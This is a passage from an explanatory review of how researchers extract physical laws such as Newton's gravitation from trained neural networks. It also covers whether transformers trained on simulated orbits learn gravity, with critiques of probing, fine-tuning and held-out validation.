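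A formula may also extrapolate better than the network it came from. Cranmer and colleagues trained a graph network on a simulation of 215,854 clumps of dark matter to predict how far the density around each clump exceeds the average. In one test, they left out the 20% of clumps with the densest surroundings. The network's mean error rose from 0.063 on the training data to 0.142 on the omitted clumps, while the extracted formula's error rose from 0.081 to 0.089.

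With all the data, the formula had an error of 0.088, against 0.121 for one that scientists had designed by hand. The paper calls this formula a new law, but there is no known law to check it against. It adds up the masses of neighbouring clumps, weighting each by its distance with a fitted exponent of 20.3. An exponent this large acts almost as a cut-off: a neighbour 20% beyond a certain distance counts only about 2% as much as one well inside it. The hand-designed formula also adds up the mass within a fixed distance, so the new formula may be a better-tuned version of it.

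In *Scientific Machine Learning of Chaotic Systems Learns Reduced-Order Equations for Neural Populations* (2026), Chesebro, Hofmann and colleagues treat symbolic regression as a "sparsifying projection" of the trained network. They test the extracted equations by simulating them without the network. They recovered the right functional forms for two chaotic systems even when the noise in one measured variable was five times as large as the signal. But they caution that zero loss does not guarantee a unique law, and that shortening the formula afterwards does not guarantee one either.

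### Gravity from the motion of the planets

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the procedure to the solar system. They took the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and all moons heavier than $10^{18}$ kg) from NASA's Horizons at 30-minute intervals. They trained on thirty years of data, starting in January 1980, and validated on the next three. Horizons calculates positions from a gravitational model fitted to observations, so these data are cleaner than raw telescope readings and already follow a known law.

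The researchers built more physics into this network than Cranmer and colleagues had:

- The network received only the displacement between two bodies, so their absolute position could not matter. Random rotations of the training data discouraged it from favouring any direction.
- It computed one force for each pair and applied the opposite force to the other body, as Newton's third law requires.
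- It divided the total force on each body by a trainable number, which plays the role of mass in Newton's second law.

The mean squared relative error of the predicted accelerations was about 0.2%, which corresponds to a typical error of 4%. The network's simulated orbits drifted away from the true ones after several months. The researchers then gave 500 examples of the learned force to PySR, an open-source program similar to Eureqa. It tested over 100 million formulas built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The one with the highest score was Newton's law of gravitation,

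$$\vec F = -\frac{G M_1 M_2}{r^3}\,\vec r.$$

This formula predicted the orbits better than the network did. The learned masses had an average error of 9.1%. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%.

The third law allows the data to determine the ratios between masses. Suppose that body $j$ gives body $i$ an acceleration of $Gm_j/r^2$, and let $w_i$ and $w_j$ be the learned masses. To produce the right accelerations, the network must learn a force of $w_i\,Gm_j/r^2$ on body $i$ and $w_j\,Gm_i/r^2$ on body $j$. The third law makes these equal, so $w_i/w_j = m_i/m_j$. Without it, the network could give each body any learned mass and adjust the force to match.

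This argument works only if both accelerations can be measured. A light body hardly moves its neighbours, and its mass cancels out of its own acceleration. As expected, bodies with little gravitational influence on others tended to have the largest mass errors, including Mercury, Venus and small moons such as Phoebe and Nereid.

Orbits cannot determine the overall scale of the masses. The acceleration of body $i$ is

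$$\vec a_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{G m_j}{r_{ij}^3}\,\vec r_{ij},$$

where $\vec r_{ij}$ points from body $i$ to body $j$. If we multiply every mass by $c$ and divide $G$ by $c$, each term contains

$$\frac{G}{c}\cdot c\,m_j = G m_j,$$

so every acceleration is unchanged. For example, a Sun of $1.99 \times 10^{30}$ kg with $G = 6.67 \times 10^{-11}$ in standard units accelerates the Earth at 0.0059 m/s². A Sun twice as heavy, with half the value of $G$, does exactly the same.

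Lemos and colleagues removed this freedom by fixing the Sun's mass at 1. They state in their abstract that the method needed no assumptions about masses or physical constants, but this applies only to mass ratios and to $G$ in units of the Sun's mass. Converting the results to kilograms requires a different kind of measurement, such as the pull between two known masses in a laboratory.

### Mixed particles and simulated neurons

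Allier, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing heterogeneous dynamical systems with graph neural networks*, extended the approach to simulations that mix particles with different hidden properties. The network represents these properties with two trainable numbers per particle. In a simulation of 960 particles with a gravity-like attraction, symbolic regression recovered the inverse-square dependence and all 16 different masses. The recovered masses had the right scale because the simulation sets $G$ to 1, which makes the coefficient of $1/r^2$ the mass itself. The network's own long simulations were inaccurate because small errors accumulated, so a poor long forecast does not rule out a correct force law.

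For particles with charges of $-1$, 1 and 2, the search gave only the strength of the force between each pair. The researchers had to assume that these strengths were products $q_iq_j$, and then solved for the charges to within 0.02. Even exact products do not determine the overall sign, because charges of 1, $-1$ and $-2$ have the same products. For simulated flocks, in which each member reacts to its neighbours' positions and velocities, the search did not find the formula, but the researchers could estimate most of its coefficients once they supplied the correct formula themselves.

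Learning the connections in a network leaves another scale undetermined. In a simulated signalling network with 998 nodes, node $j$ affects node $i$ through $A_{ij}f(u_j)$, where $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection and $f$ is a shared function of the sender's activity $u_j$. Doubling $f$ and halving every $A_{ij}$ leaves this product unchanged. Symbolic regression on $f$ returned a scale factor. After the researchers used it to correct the learned strengths, these matched the true ones.

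Allier, Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural networks uncover structure and functions underlying the activity of simulated neural assemblies*, applied the method to between 1,000 and 8,000 simulated neurons. One neuron affects another through $g\,W_{ij}\,\psi(x_j)$, where $g$ is an overall strength, $W_{ij}$ the connection weight and $\psi$ a function of the sender's activity. The activity data constrain only the product of the three, so the researchers needed conventions to separate them. They used the known value $g = 10$ to compare the learned weights with the true ones, and scaled $\psi$ to a maximum of 1. They also penalised any $\psi$ that decreased, because reversing the signs of both $W_{ij}$ and $\psi$ leaves the product unchanged.

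With these conventions, the learned weights matched the true ones almost perfectly, even when there were 64 million. In a recording of real neurons, nobody would know $g$ beforehand, so the method could give only relative weights.

The formulas were less reliable when $\psi$ depended on the types of both neurons. Of the 16 true functions in that experiment, 12 contained a small linear term, and the search recovered this term in only three. For example, the true function for one pair of types was $\tanh(0.5x) - 0.040x$, and the search returned $0.67\tanh(x)$. The two functions differ by less than 0.14 for activities between 0 and 5, but at an activity of 20 the true function is 0.20 and the extracted one is 0.67.

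### How much physics the researchers supplied

In 2009, Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson reported in *Science* that a computer search had found Hamiltonians, Lagrangians and other laws in motion-tracking data without prior knowledge of physics. They called the results "free-form natural laws". A 2023 review, *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data*, still describes the work this way.

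Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, object that the physics was already in the score that ranked the formulas. *Science* rejected their comment, but the argument is mathematical and easy to check. They show that the published score for systems with several positions is useless as written, because every function receives the same value. They then reconstruct a score that could have produced the results. For a position $x$ with velocity $v$, it favours functions $f$ that satisfy one of the conditions

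$$\dot v\,f_v + v f_x = 0 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \dot v\,f_v - v f_x = 0.$$

With the plus sign, the condition follows from Hamilton's equations when $f$ is the Hamiltonian. With the minus sign and $f = \tfrac12 mv^2 - V(x)$, where $V$ is the potential energy, the condition becomes $m\dot v = -V'(x)$, which is Newton's second law. A search using this score therefore favours formulas that agree with classical mechanics.

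The objection is weaker for a system with one position. The condition with the plus sign then means that $f$ stays constant during the motion, so using it assumes a conserved quantity but not Hamilton's equations. Hillar and Sommer point out that any function of the energy, such as its square, also satisfies the condition. With several positions, applying the condition to one position and its velocity requires more than conservation, and the justification for this extra requirement comes from mechanics.

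A similar objection applies to the solar-system result, since Lemos and colleagues list Newton's second and third laws among their key assumptions. They reply that discovering any theory requires some constraints, and that specific laws, such as the law of a spring, can only be defined within a framework like classical mechanics. Newton's second and third laws are compatible with springs, inverse-square attractions and many other forces, so they do not determine which force is at work. Cranmer and colleagues recovered several of these forces from one type of network by changing the training data. The inverse-square dependence therefore came from the data.

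However, the extracted formula is not evidence for the framework that produced it. A network with Newton's third law built in could not have represented the unequal forces that Yu and colleagues measured between dust grains. A search limited to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division cannot return the exact formula for a force that decays exponentially with distance.

### A distribution over formulas

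A single chosen formula does not show how plausible the alternatives were. *Bayesian Inference for Missing Physics* (Strouwen, 2026) uses Bayesian symbolic regression to address this, drawing many formulas at random in proportion to their probability. The method starts from a hybrid model in which a trained network represents the missing terms. A formula's probability depends on how closely it matches the network's output and on a prior that favours simple formulas. The sampler repeatedly adds, removes or replaces part of a formula, and accepts or rejects each change according to these probabilities. Strouwen ran 100 samplers for 100,000 steps each and kept the last formula from each.

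If the formulas differ widely, the experiment may have been uninformative. In a simulated bioreactor, the missing function was the microbes' growth rate, which rises with food concentration and then levels off. When the feeding schedule was designed to reveal this function, almost all of the ten best formulas were fractions similar to the true one. A random schedule gave formulas that differed widely, and none had the right shape.

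Strouwen also tested the method on a predator–prey system with prey $x_1$ and predators $x_2$:

$$\dot x_1 = 1.3x_1 - 0.9x_1x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = -1.8x_2 + 0.8x_1x_2.$$

The model included the terms $1.3x_1$ and $-1.8x_2$, and had to learn the two interaction terms from noisy measurements. Of ten formulas drawn for the prey's interaction term, eight were equivalent to $-x_1x_2$. Another, $-(0.89x_1x_2 + 0.20)$, had nearly the right coefficient. The last was a weighted sum of the two populations, with no product. For the predators' term, six of the ten formulas were $x_1x_2$, and one was $0.79x_1x_2 + 0.26$.

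The draws strongly favour a product of the two populations, which is correct, but most have a coefficient of 1 instead of 0.9 or 0.8. Strouwen calls these formulas slightly too parsimonious, since a constant makes a formula more complex. The missing constants affect the predictions. In the true system, predator numbers hold steady when the prey population is $1.8/0.8 = 2.25$, but with a coefficient of 1 they do so at 1.8.

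The distribution also understates the uncertainty, because it is based on comparing formulas with the output of one trained network, not with the measurements. If that network is wrong, the draws can closely match one another and still be wrong. Strouwen originally intended to compare the formulas directly with the measurements, but that required too much computation.

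## What transformers trained on planetary orbits have learned

Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network that had Newton's second and third laws built in and computed one force for each pair of bodies. A transformer has no component that stands for a force. It predicts the next position from a sequence of earlier ones, so researchers have to test indirectly whether it has learned gravity. Four papers from 2025 and 2026 do this with simulated orbits. Their conclusions conflict, partly because their models and measurements differ.

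### A very good forecaster

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They varied the masses and the sizes and shapes of the orbits, and left out the weak pull between planets. They recorded positions either every week or every six months, and sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins between $-50$ and 50 astronomical units (AU), where one AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Each bin is about 0.014 AU wide.

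They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each position from all the earlier ones. The training data contained 20 billion tokens, the units in which a transformer processes its input. On new solar systems, the predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true values.

Such a score is less impressive than it looks, because most of these planets move little between readings. Going by the errors that Vafa and colleagues list, repeating each planet's last position would already score about 0.998, measured against the average position on each orbit. The transformer still forecasts orbits very well. Its squared error was about 6,000 times lower than that of this simple rule one step ahead, and about 1,000 times lower 100 steps ahead.

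### The inductive bias probe

To find out whether the forecasts rest on Newtonian mechanics, Vafa and colleagues tested how the model behaves when it learns something new from a few examples. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a planet and its star consists of their two masses, their relative position and their relative velocity. Force, energy and the next position are all functions of this state. Vafa and colleagues argue that a model that has learned Newtonian mechanics should therefore favour functions of the state when it has to extrapolate. Their test, the inductive bias probe, has six steps:

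1. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, by adding up its six numbers with random weights. Label 100 points, each on a different orbit, with the value of this quantity.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the transformer on these labels, which means continuing to train its weights on the new task.
3. Repeat this with other invented quantities until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
4. Give all the copies the same new inputs. For each pair of inputs, calculate how far apart the outputs are, averaged over the copies.
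5. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state instead of a sequence of positions.
6. Compare the results. If the transformer extrapolates from the state, its outputs should be close together for the same pairs of inputs as the oracle's.

Suppose two inputs end in nearly the same state. Three copies give 0.2, 1.1 and $-0.4$ for the first input, and 0.3, 1.0 and $-0.5$ for the second. The mean squared difference is 0.01, so each copy gives nearly the same output for both inputs, whichever quantity it has learned. If the outputs for the second input were 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, the difference would be 0.77, and the outputs would have to depend on something besides the state. The probe does not score accuracy, because many functions of the state are consistent with 100 labels.

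The transformer did badly. It often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones.

An experiment with the board game Othello suggests how a model can forecast well without the full state. Vafa and colleagues took models that almost always predicted legal moves and fine-tuned them to output the board. The boards they produced were often wrong, but many of the wrong boards allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The models had kept enough of the board to predict the next move, which was all their training required.

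### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to output the gravitational force. For the eight planets of our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the recorded points, at most ten per planet. The model predicted the force poorly at the remaining points. An oracle that averaged the supplied forces for the two most similar states did well with the same amount of data.

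In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned the model on the strength of the force in 9,000 systems with one planet each, plus two labelled points from each of 1,000 test systems. They then drew five samples of 1,000 predictions from the test systems and ran the formula search PySR on each. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ is the planet's mass, $m_2$ the star's and $r$ the distance between them. The search returned these formulas, each up to a constant factor:

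| Sample | Formula for the strength of the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\dfrac{1}{\sin(r - 0.24)} + 1.45\right)\cdot\dfrac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos\left(\sin\dfrac{0.48}{m_1}\right)$ |
| 4 | $\sin\left(r + 8569.2 + \dfrac{1}{m_1}\right)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

When Vafa and colleagues ran the same search on the oracle's predictions, it returned Newton's law for all five samples.

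None of the formulas in the table approximates gravity, even roughly. The planets had at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so the formula for sample 2 is practically the constant 0.54. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. However, all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which computes one function. The disagreement between the formulas shows that no short formula in $m_1$, $m_2$ and $r$ describes this function well, but it does not show that the network switches between laws.

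The oracle also had an advantage because it received the planet's mass $m_1$ as an input, but the transformer did not. A planet's orbit contains almost no information about its own mass, as with the light bodies in the solar-system data of Lemos and colleagues. The two labelled points per test system made up for the missing input only if the transformer could use them to infer that factor.

This doesn't explain the whole failure. In the solar-system test, Vafa and colleagues scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the masses, and the model still did badly. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motions reveal both masses. Its inductive bias was again poor, and the formula search returned $m_1/e^r$.

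These tests measure how the transformer extrapolates after fine-tuning on a small set of labels. They cannot show whether its activations encoded the force before fine-tuning, or whether its forecasts depended on it. Vafa and colleagues studied behaviour instead of probing the activations because, if many different quantities can be predicted from the activations, a probe does not show which of them the model uses.

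### Rounded coordinates and drifting orbits

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) identifies the division of coordinates into bins as one possible cause of the failure. The transformer treats each bin as a token and represents it by a list of numbers, called an embedding, that starts out random. The coordinates 1.005 AU and 1.02 AU fall into neighbouring bins, but their embeddings are initially no more alike than those of bins at opposite ends of the range, so the model has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

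To test how well the model released by Vafa and colleagues had learned this, Liu and colleagues found the weighted sum of each embedding's 768 numbers that best predicted the bin's true coordinate. The $R^2$ was about 0.86. For bins spread evenly over 100 AU, this means a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn.

Liu and colleagues call such a poor map a "deal breaker", because the model cannot calculate the distance $r$ without a good one. That seems too strong, because the model's accurate forecasts mean that it distinguishes nearby positions somehow, even if a weighted sum of the embedding does not recover them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map could be stored in a nonlinear form.

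In smaller experiments with sine waves, the map improved with more data and with fewer bins. The gap between its $R^2$ and a perfect 1 was proportional to the number of bins to the power 1.33 and inversely proportional to the number of training tokens to the power 1.15. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

Rounding also makes the force hard to detect. In one week, the Sun's gravity shifts the Earth by about 0.0145 AU, the width of a single bin, from where it would be if it repeated its previous week's movement in a straight line. For Jupiter, the shift is 27 times smaller. A few recent positions therefore contain almost no information about the force on an outer planet, and a model has to combine many of them to forecast the planet's path.

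Vafa and colleagues had tried the obvious remedy, giving the transformer its coordinates as ordinary numbers, and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to accumulating errors. To forecast many steps ahead, a model has to use its own predictions as inputs, and small mistakes can grow until the predicted planet falls into the star or flies away. Bins limit this drift by restricting the outputs to a fixed set of values.

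Liu and colleagues countered the drift by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better forecasts than bins for every size of training set they tried. Without noise, ordinary numbers could do worse than bins when there was plenty of data, which fits what Vafa and colleagues found.

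### Forces or ellipses

With these repairs, a transformer that received 100 past positions still had no precise representation of the force. Liu and colleagues then changed the context length, the number of past positions the model can use. Newton's law is a second-order equation, so for a short time step $\Delta t$ two positions are nearly enough to predict the next:

$$q(t+\Delta t) \approx 2q(t) - q(t-\Delta t) + \ddot q(t)\,\Delta t^2.$$

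Suppose a planet moves in a circular orbit of radius 1 at speed 1, with a time step of 0.2. Its last two positions are $(0.980, -0.199)$ and $(1, 0)$. If it continued in a straight line, its next position would be $(1.020, 0.199)$. The acceleration is $(-1, 0)$, and multiplying it by $0.2^2 = 0.04$ gives a correction of $(-0.04, 0)$. The corrected prediction, $(0.980, 0.199)$, matches the true position to three decimals.

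A model that receives only two positions therefore needs something equivalent to the force. With 100 positions, a model can also predict by fitting an ellipse to the past path and continuing along it, much as Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them.

Liu and colleagues searched the activations of both models with linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of activations. They probed for the force and its components, the ellipse's two half-axes, and a vector that points to the planet's closest approach to the star. The table gives the approximate $R^2$ in the best layer.

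| Past positions available | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The paper calls the model with a context of two positions Newtonian and the one with a context of 100 Keplerian. At context lengths in between, the scores changed gradually from one pattern to the other.

Both models fit the data, but the Keplerian model made better long-range forecasts. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its use of the whole path, which makes it less sensitive to noise. A researcher who chose the model with the lower forecast error would therefore get the less precise force.

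The scores of about 0.9 show that each model also partly encodes the other's variables, as expected, since position and velocity determine the ellipse. In the units of this experiment, the semi-major axis is $1/(2/r - v^2)$, so at $r = 1$ it is 1 for a planet with speed 1 and 1.79 for a planet with speed 1.2. Activations that represent the state well will therefore usually correlate with the ellipse too. "Newtonian" and "Keplerian" describe which quantities are easiest to read out of a model, and the difference is one of degree.

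The orbits had many shapes, so the data did not have the ambiguity that Yuan and Liu found in a single circular orbit. In other respects the task was easier than the one Vafa and colleagues had set, because it had one time step, one planet and a fixed star of constant mass. If the star's mass varied, the same two positions could lead to different next positions, and the model would need at least a third position to tell the cases apart. The high score for force therefore doesn't show that the transformer can learn how gravity depends on mass.

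Part of that score also follows from accurate prediction alone. If we rearrange the equation above, the acceleration is a weighted sum of three positions, the two inputs and the output:

$$\ddot q(t) \approx \frac{q(t+\Delta t) - 2q(t) + q(t-\Delta t)}{\Delta t^2}.$$

A linear probe can recover the force's components from any layer that represents these three positions accurately in linear form, regardless of how the network makes its prediction. The strength of the force is not a weighted sum of positions, so the probe's high score on strength is better evidence that the network computes something like gravity.

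### Probes find what one looks for

Liu and colleagues caution that a probe requires the researcher to know in advance what to look for. They knew Newton's and Kepler's descriptions and tested for both. If a network used some other description that is equivalent on these orbits, both kinds of probe could still score highly, and the scores would not reveal the alternative. For an unknown system, researchers would have no list of quantities to try. Liu and colleagues also note that a network whose activations encode force does not necessarily output Newton's equations, and that someone would still have to extract them.

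Liu and colleagues' evidence comes from probes alone. In their work on oscillators, Kantamneni and colleagues also overwrote activations to see whether the predictions remained accurate. Without such a test, we know that force can be decoded from the two-position model, but not whether the model's predictions depend on it. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model based on forces would do better in situations unlike its training data.

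### Does fine-tuning damage what it measures?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that Vafa and colleagues destroyed the physics they were looking for by fine-tuning the network. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so a researcher who finds no law afterwards cannot tell whether the original network had learned one. Internò and colleagues propose freezing the network and training only a linear probe on its activations.

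They repeated the orbital experiment with a 109-million-parameter transformer and compared several ways of obtaining the force from it. The scores below come from 50 test sets outside the training distribution.

| Method | Correlation with true force | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2 |
| Linear probe on frozen activations | 0.91 | 24.5 |
| Small neural network on frozen activations | 0.88 | 22.5 |
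| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5 |

The gap between 0.45 and 0.91 indicates that the transformer had turned the positions into something much closer to force before anyone fine-tuned it.

Internò and colleagues then looked at what fine-tuning had changed. The weights in the early layers moved by less than 2%, while those in the deeper layers moved by around 10%. The deeper layers' activations also changed greatly, with a similarity score below 0.2, where 1 means no change. Among the neurons that had changed most, the best correlation with the planet's speed and with its distance from the star fell by about 0.15, but the correlation with mass did not fall. They suggest that narrow data caused the loss. Every star in their fine-tuning data had the mass of the Sun, so the model could fit the labels with shortcuts that would fail on other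 data.

Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network had already learned. In a simulated supernova, the networks that Internò and colleagues tested predicted the gas poorly, and linear probes for its internal energy reached a correlation of about 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71. The fine-tuned network had learned the task from the new labels, so its score was weak evidence of what the original network had contained.

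This is good evidence that fine-tuning can alter the activations a great deal. It is weaker evidence about why Vafa and colleagues found no law of gravity:

- Narrow data may explain the failure on our solar system, where there is only one star. But the five formulas came from a model fine-tuned on about 9,000 systems with stars of many different masses.
- The comparison may have been uneven. Internò and colleagues list 10,000 trajectories for training their probes, while the fine-tuning data had a single stellar mass. Some of the gap could come from the data instead of the method.
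- They chose the layer to probe by its performance on the same 50 test sets, which tends to flatter the probe.
- On the real planets, the frozen probe worked less evenly. Its correlation with the true force was about 0.4 for Venus, and its average error for Uranus was about 70%.

The frozen network did not yield Newton's law either. The best formula the search found for the probe's output was $0.1/r^2$ plus a sine term that depends on the distance and the star's mass. The inverse-square term contains neither mass, whereas Newton's law multiplies it by both. Internò and colleagues treat the sine as residual noise and the rest as the recovered law. The simplest formula they list, $1/(1/r + 1.16)$, gives a force that grows with distance, from 0.46 at $r = 1$ to 0.79 at $r = 10$. The frozen activations contain a quantity that correlates strongly with force, but deriving an inverse-square law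 from it depends on knowing which term to keep.

### Changing one ingredient at a time

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained transformers of about the same size on 100,000 simulated orbits, keeping the bins. They compared a plain model with versions that had some physics added:

- Some had to output a physical quantity as well during training, either the force or the angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. The forecasts did not use this extra output.
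- Others predicted changes in the planet's position relative to its star.
- Some of these relative models had a temporal target, which trained the activations to change predictably as the planet moved.
- Another relative model had a pairwise module, which proposed the next movement from the bodies' relative positions and motions.

Christou and colleagues measured how well each version forecast 128 steps. Separately, they fine-tuned each version on 25 force labels per orbit and compared the directions of its predicted forces with the true directions at 424 other points. A direction score of 1 means every predicted force points in the true direction, and 0 means no agreement on average.

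| Model | Squared forecast error (AU²) | Force direction after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.08 | 0.34 |
| Plain, with force as extra target | 4.88 | 0.28 |
| Plain, with angular momentum as extra target | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Relative | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Relative, with temporal target | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Relative, with pairwise module | 0.06 | 0.25 |

The model that forecast best had the lowest direction score. Training with the true force as an extra target improved neither the forecasts nor the direction scores. So, at least in these models, good forecasts did not mean that the force was readily learned. The forecast errors are averages over three random seeds, but the direction scores come from a single seed, so the models' ranking by direction score could change.

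Most of the plain models' average forecast error comes from one of the three, which had an error of 2.97. When Christou and colleagues extended the comparison to five seeds, the median error was 0.18 for the plain model and 0.13 with angular momentum as an extra target. They also tried a different extra target, of the same typical size but not conserved. Angular momentum gave better forecasts than this target in only three of the five pairs, so its benefit may have little to do with conservation. Adding angular momentum did not help the model learn the force, since the direction score over five seeds was 0.29 with or without it.

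Even the score for force direction can mislead. On one orbit, Christou and colleagues replaced all of a model's force predictions with their average, which always points in the same direction. The direction score rose from 0.37 to 0.39. This can happen on an elongated orbit because the planet moves slowly when it is far from the star and so spends much of its time on one side. They picked this orbit after looking at the results, so the example doesn't show how often this happens.

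The choice of score can also reverse a ranking. The relative model with the temporal target gave the most accurate force directions. But its error in the whole force vector, pooled over all the orbits, was 0.66, compared with 0.45 for the plain model. The pooled score gives the most weight to orbits with strong forces.

Christou and colleagues also tried the method Internò and colleagues recommend. They froze four of the relative models and trained linear probes to read the acceleration from their activations. The errors were between 0.987 and 0.994, on a scale where always answering zero gives 1, and the direction scores were about 0.2. The models forecast orbits well, but the probes recovered almost no usable acceleration from them. Fine-tuning could not have destroyed this information, because the models had not been fine-tuned.

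### Which disagreements concern the models

Vafa and colleagues disagree with Internò and colleagues mainly about measurement. They studied transformers of the same design, and both could be right, because the activations may contain a good approximation of the force even if the model does not rely on it when learning from a few labels. Both are claims about what the model has learned, but each paper tests only one of them. Internò and colleagues regard the loss of distance and speed during fine-tuning as damage caused by the measurement method. By Vafa and colleagues' definition, the loss is part of the result, because a model that discards distance while learning about force has no inductive bias toward Newtonian mechanics.

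Liu and colleagues write that Vafa and colleagues found no gravitational law in the transformer's internal representations, but Vafa and colleagues tested how the model adapts and deliberately avoided judging its representations. Liu and colleagues' high probe scores therefore do not overturn the earlier finding. To overturn it, someone would have to run the inductive bias probe on the two-position model.

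Newtonian and Keplerian transformers really are different models. Liu and colleagues used the same kind of data and the same probes for both, and the probe scores changed when they changed the context length.

The conflict between the two sets of frozen probes is harder to explain. Internò and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 with the force, while Christou and colleagues found almost no readable acceleration. Christou and colleagues trained their models on a hundredth as many sequences and simulated pairs of bodies with comparable masses. The two groups also scored their probes differently. In Christou and colleagues' data, accelerations vary by a factor of more than 10,000 between the closest and the most distant orbits, so a few close orbits can dominate a squared error. That cannot fully explain their low direction scores, which ignore the size of the acceleration. Neither group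 applied its own scores to the other's models, which would show how much of the conflict comes from the models.

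## Tests that separate a law from other functions that fit

The orbital transformers' good forecasts were not enough to determine what they had learned. Leo Breiman described the same difficulty in statistics in 2001. He pointed out that many different models often predict equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. In one of his examples, a regression may use any five of thirty variables. There are 142,506 possible choices, and many of them typically fit almost as well as the best one, even though they explain the outcome with different variables. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same error on test data.

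Anyone who presents a plotted component or an extracted formula as a law needs evidence against the other functions that fit the data. Some tests can rule out far more of these functions than other tests can.

### Why held-out data are not enough

The usual check is to hold out a random part of the data, train on the rest, and measure the error on the held-out part. This can detect a model that has memorised noise, but not one that is wrong only at unvisited states, because the held-out recordings pass through the same states as the training recordings. If every recording of the spring stays within 3 cm, a network that has learned $-4x$ plus the bump between 3 and 4 cm described earlier has the same held-out error as the true law, however many recordings the researcher holds out.

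Rare visits to other states help only a little. If one recording in 1,000 goes beyond 3 cm, a set of 100 held-out recordings has a 90% chance of containing no such recording. If it contains one, averaging over the set divides that recording's contribution to the error by 100.

An attractor is a state or set of states that a system settles into, such as a resting point or a repeating cycle, and its basin is the set of starting states that lead to it. For systems with more than one attractor, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) prove in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* that if the data cover only some basins, infinitely many smooth vector fields have zero error in those basins and an error above some fixed amount elsewhere. The result requires a technical condition on the motion in the missing basins and holds for any training loss.

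### Retraining from different starting weights

The easiest additional test is to train the same network again from different random weights. If the runs disagree, the data and training do not determine a single function, as with the augmented neural ODE whose hidden variable differed between two runs. But runs may agree only because they share a bias.

Göring and colleagues found such a bias with a Duffing oscillator that has two resting positions. A simple law of this kind is

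$$\ddot x = x - x^3 - 0.5v.$$

The mass can rest at $x = 1$ or $x = -1$. It settles at 1 when released from rest at 1.2, and at $-1$ when released from rest at $-1.2$. Göring and colleagues trained three widely used kinds of model on four recordings from a single basin, 50 times for each kind. The models reproduced those recordings but generally got the other basin wrong, and more data from the same basin did not help. The same kinds of model could learn both basins when the data included both.

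The random starting weights partly explain this. In simulations of one type of recurrent network before any training, every network with weights of the usual size had a single resting point. Larger starting weights produced richer behaviour but made the networks almost impossible to train.

Training also introduced a bias. Göring and colleagues took 20 models that were already accurate in both basins and retrained each one 20 times on data from only one. The error in the other basin rose about 20-fold, while the error in the retrained basin hardly changed. The correct models were not at a minimum of the loss, so training without data from the second basin moved their weights away from the correct solution. Fifty runs that lack a second resting position are therefore poor evidence that the real system lacks one. Changing the type of network may remove some shared bias, but all three types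 had the same problem here.

### Starting from states the model has not seen

A recording from a new starting state tests the learned function somewhere else. Yang, Malpica-Morales and colleagues (2026), in *MPINeuralODE*, tried this on the Lotka–Volterra equations for prey $x$ and predators $y$:

$$\dot x = 1.5x - xy, \qquad \dot y = xy - 3y.$$

The populations rise and fall in closed loops around an equilibrium at $(3, 1.5)$. Each loop has its own constant value of

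$$H = x - 3\ln x + y - 1.5\ln y.$$

A plain neural ODE fitted the recordings well, but when it forecast from new starting populations, the populations spiralled instead of returning to their starting values. Yang and colleagues compared it with three modified versions. The first added a penalty for departing from known physics, the second trained on a wider range of starting populations with each recording cut into four segments, and the third, MPINeuralODE, combined both changes. Yang and colleagues also fitted the true equations with only the four constants unknown. Drift in the table is the average change in $H$ along a forecast, as a fraction of its starting value.

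| Model | Squared error, familiar starts | Squared error, new starts | Drift in $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural ODE | 1.31 | 20.46 | 1.08 |
| With physics penalty | 2.68 | 16.56 | 0.940 |
| With wider range of starts | 2.66 | 16.10 | 0.943 |
| MPINeuralODE | 3.31 | 15.63 | 0.926 |
| True equations, constants unknown | $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.0035 |

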